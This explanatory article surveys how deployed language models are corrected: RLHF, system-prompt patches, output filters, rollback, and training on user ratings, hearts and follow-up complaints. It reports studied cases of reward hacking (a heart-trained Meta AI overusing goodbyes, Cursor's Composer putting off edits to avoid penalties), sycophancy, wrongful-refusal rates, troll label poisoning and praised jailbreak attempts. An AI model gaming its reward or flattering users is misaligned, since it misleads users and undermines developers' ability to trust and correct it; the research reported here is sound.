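# Correcting misaligned language models with parameter tuning and user feedback

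## How a deployed language model is corrected

A language model is a program that continues text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on its parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release chatbots built on these models to the public, who use them in far more ways than anyone could test beforehand. Some misaligned behaviour comes to light after release. This is output or action that departs from what the developer intended or from what serves the user, such as flattering people, deceiving them or encouraging them to do harm.

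A deployed language model can be corrected through technical and policy measures. Technical measures change the system itself: its training data, the scores that guide its training, its parameters, or the software around it. Policy measures give people a way to report bad behaviour and require someone, sometimes by law, to act on the reports. Both are needed, because engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about, and a report has no effect until someone changes the system.

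### How training shapes the answers

Many technical remedies repeat part of the original training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Three further steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turn it into an assistant. The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 before it released ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process.

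1. Supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, so that it came to imitate them. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI's own customers.
2. Fitting a reward model. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate model, which gives any answer a single number. The gap between two numbers stands for a probability: if answer A scores $r_A$ and answer B scores $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
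3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the last step, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

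Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is the answer that the model $\pi$ writes to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the average, over prompts and the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward.

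The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained to maximize the reward model's scores without limit will learn to produce bad answers that score well. The formula also shows how a small scoring error can have a large effect. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one undeserved point for a flattering answer would increase its probability relative to other answers about sevenfold.

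InstructGPT's main result was that contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Correcting the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

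InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by adding a third term to the formula that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well. The preferences the model learned came from contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The model also usually followed instructions even when they were harmful. When a prompt asked for maximal bias, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

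Developers have since made the sequence longer. Leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and then distil their skills into one. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can do without a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without one, because every prompt in the reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check. No such check exists for flattery or bad personal advice, so correcting those faults still requires human judgment at some stage. OpenAI combines that judgment with other signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind ChatGPT's reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the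 model's behaviour.

### What a developer can change after release

Retraining a model's parameters with changed data or reward signals is usually the slowest way to correct it. Lambert gives figures for Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning took about two days, with four parallel runs on 256 graphics processors each. Reinforcement learning took about five more days, and the team later improved the model by continuing its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors. Developing the training recipe beforehand can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final runs.

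Correcting a deployed model can be quick. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that collecting the reactions, turning them into rewards, adjusting the weights and testing the result takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given different versions, the retrained model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The five hours cover a routine update with the reward already defined, and discovering that the reward is wrong can take much longer.

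A change to the parameters also has the widest effect, because it applies to every conversation with the new version, including those on subjects the developer never considered. Even narrow interventions can affect unrelated behavior. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined model editing, which alters a small part of the parameters to change one stored fact or association. The edited model became more likely to endorse harmful actions and went off on political tangents, although a standard measure of its persona barely changed. The researchers also found that a model that had undergone "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge, gave blank or vague answers and fabricated more.

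An output filter is a second program, often a language model itself, that checks an answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule, without changing the original model's parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning of this kind has taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches. An ordinary classifier needs retraining for every new rule, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy, which developers can update instantly according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better, and that the policy-reading filter can be slow and expensive to run. Filters suit content that is recognisable in a single answer, such as instructions for a weapon, but are probably poor at catching flattery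 that builds up over weeks.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is quicker still. Developers use it to supply information such as the date or, in Lambert's phrase, to "patch behaviors". A change requires writing and testing a new sentence, but no training. However, it has a narrower reach. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, changes to the prompt apply in the company's Claude apps but not in its API, the interface through which other firms build products on the same models. The tendency also remains in the model's parameters, and the instruction works only to the extent that the model follows it.

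Rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model. Its main advantage is that engineers can do it before they understand the fault. However, users lose whatever was better in the withdrawn version, and rollback doesn't help if the earlier version had the same fault. Operators of AI services use it routinely. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), rollback was the mitigation in 15.2% of incidents and a configuration fix in 13.0%. Those incidents included software bugs and capacity problems, so the figures are better evidence of what engineers usually do than of how to correct misaligned behaviour. Rollback is also not always the fastest option. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, and the full rollback that began on Monday took about 24 hours.

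Developers can also restrict access to a model without changing its answers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options such as blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts per hour, prohibiting high-stakes uses and withdrawing the model entirely. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more reluctant to shut down a model once other businesses depend on it. All these options depend on the developer still controlling access. Once a company has published a model's weights for download, the restrictions are largely unenforceable, and a rollback does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

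Telling a chatbot that it is wrong does not correct it. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers criticised six models within the conversation for harmful answers they had just given. All six acknowledged the harm every time. But when the researchers repeated the original prompts in fresh sessions, on the same day and a week later, the four models that had rarely refused at first refused about as rarely as before. The parameters had not changed, and the new sessions contained no trace of the old ones.

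### What users contribute

User feedback is anything people do or say that shows what they think of an answer. A rating, usually a thumb up or down, takes the least effort. Follow-up messages carry more information, since a user who writes "that's not what I asked" has identified the problem. Actions such as keeping or deleting the code a model wrote also carry more information than a rating. Outside the conversation, users can send support tickets to the company, post publicly where journalists and rival firms can also read their comments, or file formal complaints with a regulator, which may create legal duties.

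Feedback can serve as a training signal or as a report. A training signal is used directly in training to change the model's parameters, possibly without any human reading it. A report goes to a person or process that looks for the fault and decides on a fix. Reports need a correction channel, which is a way for them to reach someone who can change the system and for the sender to learn the result.

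A single thumbs-down can be both a training signal and a report to the company. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's business products, calls such a click a "feedback report". Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for analysis, research or training. It first removes the link to the user's identity, which protects privacy but presumably also makes it hard to tell that user what came of the report. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates it, even if that user has opted out of training. OpenAI may also use conversations with its support desk to improve its models if the user has left training switched on, so a complaint may become training data.

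A training signal usually doesn't include the user's reason. A user who marks down a true but unwelcome medical answer pushes the model toward the evasive answers that another user marks down. The average of millions of clicks measures what people like, but not why. A written report can preserve the reason, but only if somebody reads it, and reading reports is harder to scale than counting clicks.

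### Correction as a loop

Any correction has four steps: notice the behaviour, diagnose its cause, change something, and check the result. For example, Cursor's monitoring showed that its Composer model was editing code less and less often and asking more clarifying questions instead. This happened because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could always avoid a penalty for a risky edit by putting it off. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward function to stop the decline in edits. Diagnosis needs to be a separate step because more training under the old reward would have made the problem worse.

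O'Brien and colleagues divide the correction of a deployed model into four stages borrowed from computer security, which are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The search for root causes is left largely until after the incident. That order makes sense for a catastrophic danger, which has to be contained immediately. With a fault such as flattery, a developer can roll the model back without a diagnosis, but then has no reason to expect the next version to be better.

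Checking a correction means testing more than the behaviour that prompted it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that retrains small models on their own failures. When only two failures remained on one benchmark, the system added 17 training examples aimed at them. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system undid the change. It could have missed this drop if it had tested only the two failures.

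There are six questions to ask about any correction: who noticed the problem (the developer, a user, a journalist or a regulator); how long it took to notice and to act; whether the developer changed the parameters or something outside them, such as the system prompt; what anyone measured afterwards, and on whom; what side effects appeared; and whether the problem came back. The last question often goes unanswered, because a fix in the system prompt lasts only until someone rewrites the prompt, and the next round of training may undo a fix in the parameters.

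## Meta's chatbots: training on users' ratings and heart reactions

In August 2022 Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in order to collect people's ratings and retrain the model on them. The model had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept notes on what users told it. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a website after agreeing that Meta might publish their conversations without identifying details. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that collecting data from paid annotators doesn't scale and may miss what interests the public. The team planned to retrain the model in large batches, not during conversations, and to publish both the data and the new versions.

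Each message had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A thumbs-down opened a menu where users could mark the message as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or bad in some other way. The chatbot then apologised with a stock phrase and sometimes asked users to say in their own words what it could have done better.

The team also compared different kinds of feedback from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. One smaller chatbot gave good responses 49.3% of the time before training on feedback, 51.3% after training on written comments and 55.5% after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It reached 56.7% after training on corrections, in which workers identified the component that had failed, such as the search query, and supplied a better output for it. Combining corrections with thumbs gave 59.1%. Detailed corrections helped more than thumbs alone, but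 the public is presumably less willing than paid workers to provide them.

Visitors to the public site rated few messages. Of 9,197 early messages from the large model, they liked 4.0% and disliked about 3%. Crowdworkers who reviewed rated messages from a smaller version agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Agreement on dislikes was easier to reach because one objection among three crowdworkers counted as a dislike.

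### Ratings in bad faith

Some of the disagreement may have come from people who wanted to teach the chatbot bad behaviour, as users of Microsoft's Tay had done. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem by training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. They used 200 messages labelled by simulated users, with about ten messages per user. With honest labels, the error rate was 4%. When half of the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%.

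The most effective defence took account of each user's record. Ju and colleagues split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on all the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the researchers discarded everything from that user. From the remaining users, they discarded only the labels that disagreed. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% when they checked labels without regard to who had given them, and 8% when they used their own knowledge of the trolls to remove the bad data.

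The defence failed against "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. A filter like this can catch a false label only if the classifier has been trained on correct labels from other users, and nobody had labelled such messages correctly. The filter also detects disagreement rather than malice, so it would probably treat a sincere user with unusual views much like a troll. Even when every user was honest, it threw out some good labels and the error rate rose from 4% to 5%.

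### Retraining on the ratings: BlenderBot 3x

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe the retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They worked with 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Only 31% of users had rated anything, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. About a quarter of the conversations were "adversarial", meaning that more than 5% of the messages had set off the safety filter.

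Crowdworkers judged a sample of these messages. They approved of 82.5% of the messages that users had left unrated and 89.7% of those that users had liked, so a like added little information. Complaints were more informative. Crowdworkers approved of only 38.4% of the messages that users had marked as off topic, although they approved of 53.2% of those marked as nonsensical. Even in adversarial conversations, they approved of 80.9% of the liked messages, which suggests that likes there were often genuine too.

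Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It matched annotators' verdicts 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after they removed unreliable users with Ju and colleagues' method. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgments, about a quarter as many, did better, at 88.8%. Adding the filtered user ratings raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison probably favours the crowdworkers, since annotators also labelled the test examples.

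The reward model then labelled the chatbot's past messages as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated. The researchers trained the chatbot to make the good messages more likely. For the bad ones, they lowered the probability of each word relative to another word that was also likely under the model. They then repeated the labelling and training with the new model's own responses. The labelling step was essential, because in trials with a 3-billion-parameter version, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain.

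The method improved the full-size chatbot by the standards of both crowdworkers and public users. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of responses good from the original model and 94.4% after three rounds of training. On the public site, the share of messages that users liked rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, while the share they disliked fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Crowdworkers found fewer nonsensical responses after training, whereas users complained of nonsense and repetition slightly more often. Those complaints were few, as the live comparison covered only 957 conversations.

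Learning from ratings did not make the chatbot safer. In the most adversarial conversations, the 3-billion-parameter version gave safe responses 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model covered many qualities besides safety, and that some of the messages it approved may have been unsafe. They separately trained the chatbot to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. At first they taught it a single stock sentence, but it overused the sentence so much that the reward model approved only 39.7% of its responses, down from 90.4%. They then varied the sentence and penalised it in harmless conversations, which restored the chatbot's general quality. Their safety classifier rated 99.6% of its responses in the hardest conversations as safe.

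Nonsensical and off-topic responses were still the most common faults, and the chatbot could still say inappropriate things when users provoked it. The ratings also depended on who visited. A small advertising campaign before the launch had attracted far fewer hostile users than the publicity afterwards, which brought many conversations about divisive politics and Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues also left users' written comments, the part of the interface closest to a report, out of the new model's training.

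### Hearts as a reward in Meta AI

Three years after BlenderBot 3, Meta researchers tried an even simpler signal in Meta AI, the company's general assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to a response by holding a finger on it. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of responses, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end on a warm note.

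The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, given the response, the user's prompt and up to ten earlier turns. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, was content with it or didn't know about the heart button. When the researchers compared pairs of later responses, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

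A heart also applies to a single response, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had compared several answers to the same prompt. It may reflect the user's mood or an earlier part of the conversation as much as the response itself. Han and colleagues tested whether the lack of comparisons mattered. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and trained on separate good and bad labels. Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers fell by only 3%. But those labels came from deliberate comparisons, so the test doesn't show what happens when only one user in a thousand chooses to give feedback.

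The reward model predicted well which new versions of Meta AI would get more hearts. The researchers used it to score ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts during live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score to stop a release that users would like less, provided it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise this score, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score works as a training reward.

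To find out, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each learned from a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both derived from paid annotators' judgments. The versions differed in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A run took one to two days on 256 graphics processors. They then compared the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

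Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower heart weight and by 28% with the higher one. The table shows the rates per million responses, along with the results of the researchers' offline tests of helpfulness and safety.

| Heart weight | Hearts per million | Responses with "bye" per million | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety test | Wrongful refusals in test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
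| 0 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 20,000 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 28,000 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

A 28% increase thus means 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. With the margin of error, the gain is 187 to 374 hearts per million for the higher weight and 7 to 187 for the lower one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent, although they assigned whole users to versions and one user can give many hearts. With a stricter calculation, the range for the lower weight might include zero.

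The reward model also overestimated the improvement. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while the live gains were 9.7% and 28%. It still ranked the three versions correctly, so the score remained useful for choosing between them.

### What the hearts cost

Only differences between helpfulness scores have meaning, so the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 is hard to interpret as a percentage. By the formula for InstructGPT's reward model, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original answer about 56% of the time. With the lower heart weight, the gap is 0.07, and they would prefer it about 52% of the time. In the safety test, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.4 percentage points with the lower weight and 1.3 with the higher one. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't apply to ordinary conversations.

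The heart reward penalised some correct refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left the data largely unchanged and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Judging by the safety scores, it did so only partly.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of responses hardly changed. Messages containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average message in the training data, and the version with the highest heart weight learned to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish several times. In another, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up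 questions as the original.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. The goodbyes probably earned few hearts. The higher heart weight added 20,800 goodbyes per million responses. If each attracted hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as a fault. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower heart weight, but that version also produced goodbyes nearly three times as often as the original. They found the problem by reading responses and counting phrases. Users rarely give hearts, so a missing heart reveals little about whether a user disliked a goodbye.

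### What a heart measures

A heart shows that someone liked a response enough to react to it at that moment, but it shows little about whether the response was true. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want but agreeing with them can do harm. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training on approval can even produce manipulation.

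Han and colleagues justify the choice of hearts by their link to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared users, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. When the share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. A similar difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

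This is weak support for rewarding hearts. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case adding hearts would not bring anyone back. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny at the scale of the experiment. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, whereas the 28% gain was only 0.028 points. That gain would multiply the odds of returning by $1.08^{0.0028}$, or about 1.0002. Among a million users of whom half would have returned anyway, about 54 more would come back.

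Retention is also an imperfect measure of welfare, because people may return to a service out of habit or dependence as well as because it helps them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI that sought a relationship with people increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 percentage points. People who felt more distress at separation from the AI also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship. This is only a correlation, but it shows why a return visit is not clear evidence that the AI helped. Meta has faced a related problem in Reels, its short-video feed, where recommendations normally rely on signals like watch time and likes. Meta (2026) reports that feedback on how people perceive the videos, such as whether they match their interests, can significantly improve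 these recommendations.

Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim that they measure true satisfaction. To address the objection, they balance hearts against other rewards and give them a low weight. The lower weight limited the damage, but balancing protects only the qualities that another reward measures, and none of the three rewards was designed to detect dependence. The rewards also applied to separate sets of prompts, so an effusive goodbye in response to a heart prompt did not also have to score well on helpfulness. For future work, the researchers propose giving the heart reward only to responses that also score high on helpfulness. That would probably stop most of the misplaced goodbyes, but flattery that annotators find helpful would still pass.

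A later Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), decided against using such signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, covers the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user would continue the conversation. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictor scored flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compare this with the flattery in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer instead, which would help explain why Han and colleagues' models asked fewer questions.

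The team still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help choose good responses to train on, but made paid annotators' preferences the main reward. Training on annotators' preferences also led to over-optimisation. The reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version's responses higher 70.7% of the time, but in the live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the new version used far more emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

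These safeguards make the reward a better guide to engagement, the stated goal of Nie and colleagues. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them. Neither measure shows whether a user enjoys the company or has come to depend on it.

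## Learning from what users write back: two studies of chat logs

A user's follow-up message can show how to correct an answer, which a heart or thumb rating can't do. For example, if a chatbot gives a full sentence when the user asked for a yes or a no, the reply "I said YES or NO only" implies that the answer should have been a single word.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much this detail helps. They had a language model insert one error into each of a set of good answers, such as by swapping cause and effect. Another model then tried to improve the damaged answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired 49% of the errors without help. It repaired 60% when the feedback said only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys. It repaired 66% when the feedback described the problem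 and 81% when it explained the fix.

Follow-ups are also far more common than hearts, which Meta AI's users gave to about 0.1% of responses. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages repeated an earlier request and added feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Only 1.25% were praise, and most of the rest were new requests.

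The messages can be hard for a person or program to interpret. "Could you label the y-axis?" may mean that the chart was faulty or that the user has just thought of something else. Some feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A chatbot that learned from this to make all pasta recipes vegan would be worse for most people. When the researchers had a model sort real feedback from chat logs, it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human annotator accepted 86% of a sample of its classifications.

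### Recognising feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined how often users give feedback and whether it can improve a model. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first as containing praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with a correction, a complaint without one, a request for missing information, or no feedback.

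Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, a complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories. People can therefore recognise feedback fairly reliably, though both labellers were researchers on the study and worked from shared guidelines.

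In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These rates are much higher than Jin and colleagues' 27%, probably because the sampled conversations were unusually long, with about six labelled messages each, whereas the average WildChat conversation has 2.5 turns. Conversations often become long because the user still hasn't got a satisfactory answer. Jin and colleagues also found that feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn.

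Automatic detection of feedback worked poorly. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation and some labelled examples. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Its overall accuracy was 42%, while labelling every message as feedback would have achieved 67%. In a test that separated praise from complaints, only 30% of the supposed complaints and 26% of the supposed praise were genuine. Today's models would probably do better, but Liu and colleagues used this detector to select data for their later experiments, so many of the "complaints" there may have been ordinary messages.

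### Praise for the wrong answers

Another problem with praise was that the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than others. Liu and colleagues found this in both collections when they used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts at "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

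The difference in toxicity was small, and the unreliable detector had selected the prompts. But the examples show why rewarding whatever earns praise is risky. Complaints seem less affected, at least by refusals. The chatbots refused in fewer than 3% of their responses, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Most complaints were apparently about poor answers, so Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints.

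### Training on the content of complaints

For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the original request. The researchers gave it only the request in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each run. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

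They tested the models on MTBench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose real requests are harder and about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table shows the results of training on WildChat. The two benchmarks use different scales, but higher is better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MTBench | Mistral, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
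|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint produced the best training data for MTBench and the worst for WildBench. Training on LMSYS gave the same result on WildBench, but on MTBench the complaints helped only Vicuna.

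Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training on users' unspoken wishes may make a model follow instructions less closely. This is plausible because GPT-4o-mini used the complaint to write the new answer, but the training examples paired that answer with only the original request. In the pasta case, the model would be trained to answer a request for a pasta recipe with a vegan one, and would learn to add conditions that the request didn't include.

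Jin and colleagues' method reduces this problem by giving the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. The model can then learn to suggest vegan recipes to a user who prefers them without suggesting them to everyone. The researchers also discarded any rewritten answer that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

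### Can a model judge the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. In their test on 1,000 real complaints, seeing the complaint increased the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. For the cases in which only the answer written with the complaint fixed the fault, they had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two answers. It rated the fixed answer better in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's. In the rest, it rated the unfixed answer better or called a tie.

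They argue that automatic judges favour style changes over content corrections, and tend to miss the same faults that models can't fix unaided. If so, the automatic graders in Liu and colleagues' study may have undervalued the complaints. The evidence is strongest for the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted themselves, since they knew the right answer. Even for these errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in only 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases.

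The evidence from real complaints is weaker. An answer counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, which favours answers written with knowledge of the complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with this measure, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they did not train a model on the revised answers. The fall on WildBench therefore remains partly unexplained.

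### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a method that needs neither a new answer nor a separate feedback detector. It relies on a model's ability to recognise what was wrong with an answer once it has seen the user's reply. They call this self-distillation, because the model with the reply in view acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The method has five steps:

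1. Take the conversation up to the user's request, $x$, the answer, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$.
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, based on the conversation and the tokens before it.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. Calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again.
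4. For each token, divide the new probability by the old one and take the logarithm.
5. Adjust the parameters to make tokens with a positive result more likely and tokens with a negative result less likely.

For the token at position $i$, written $y_i$, the learning signal is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

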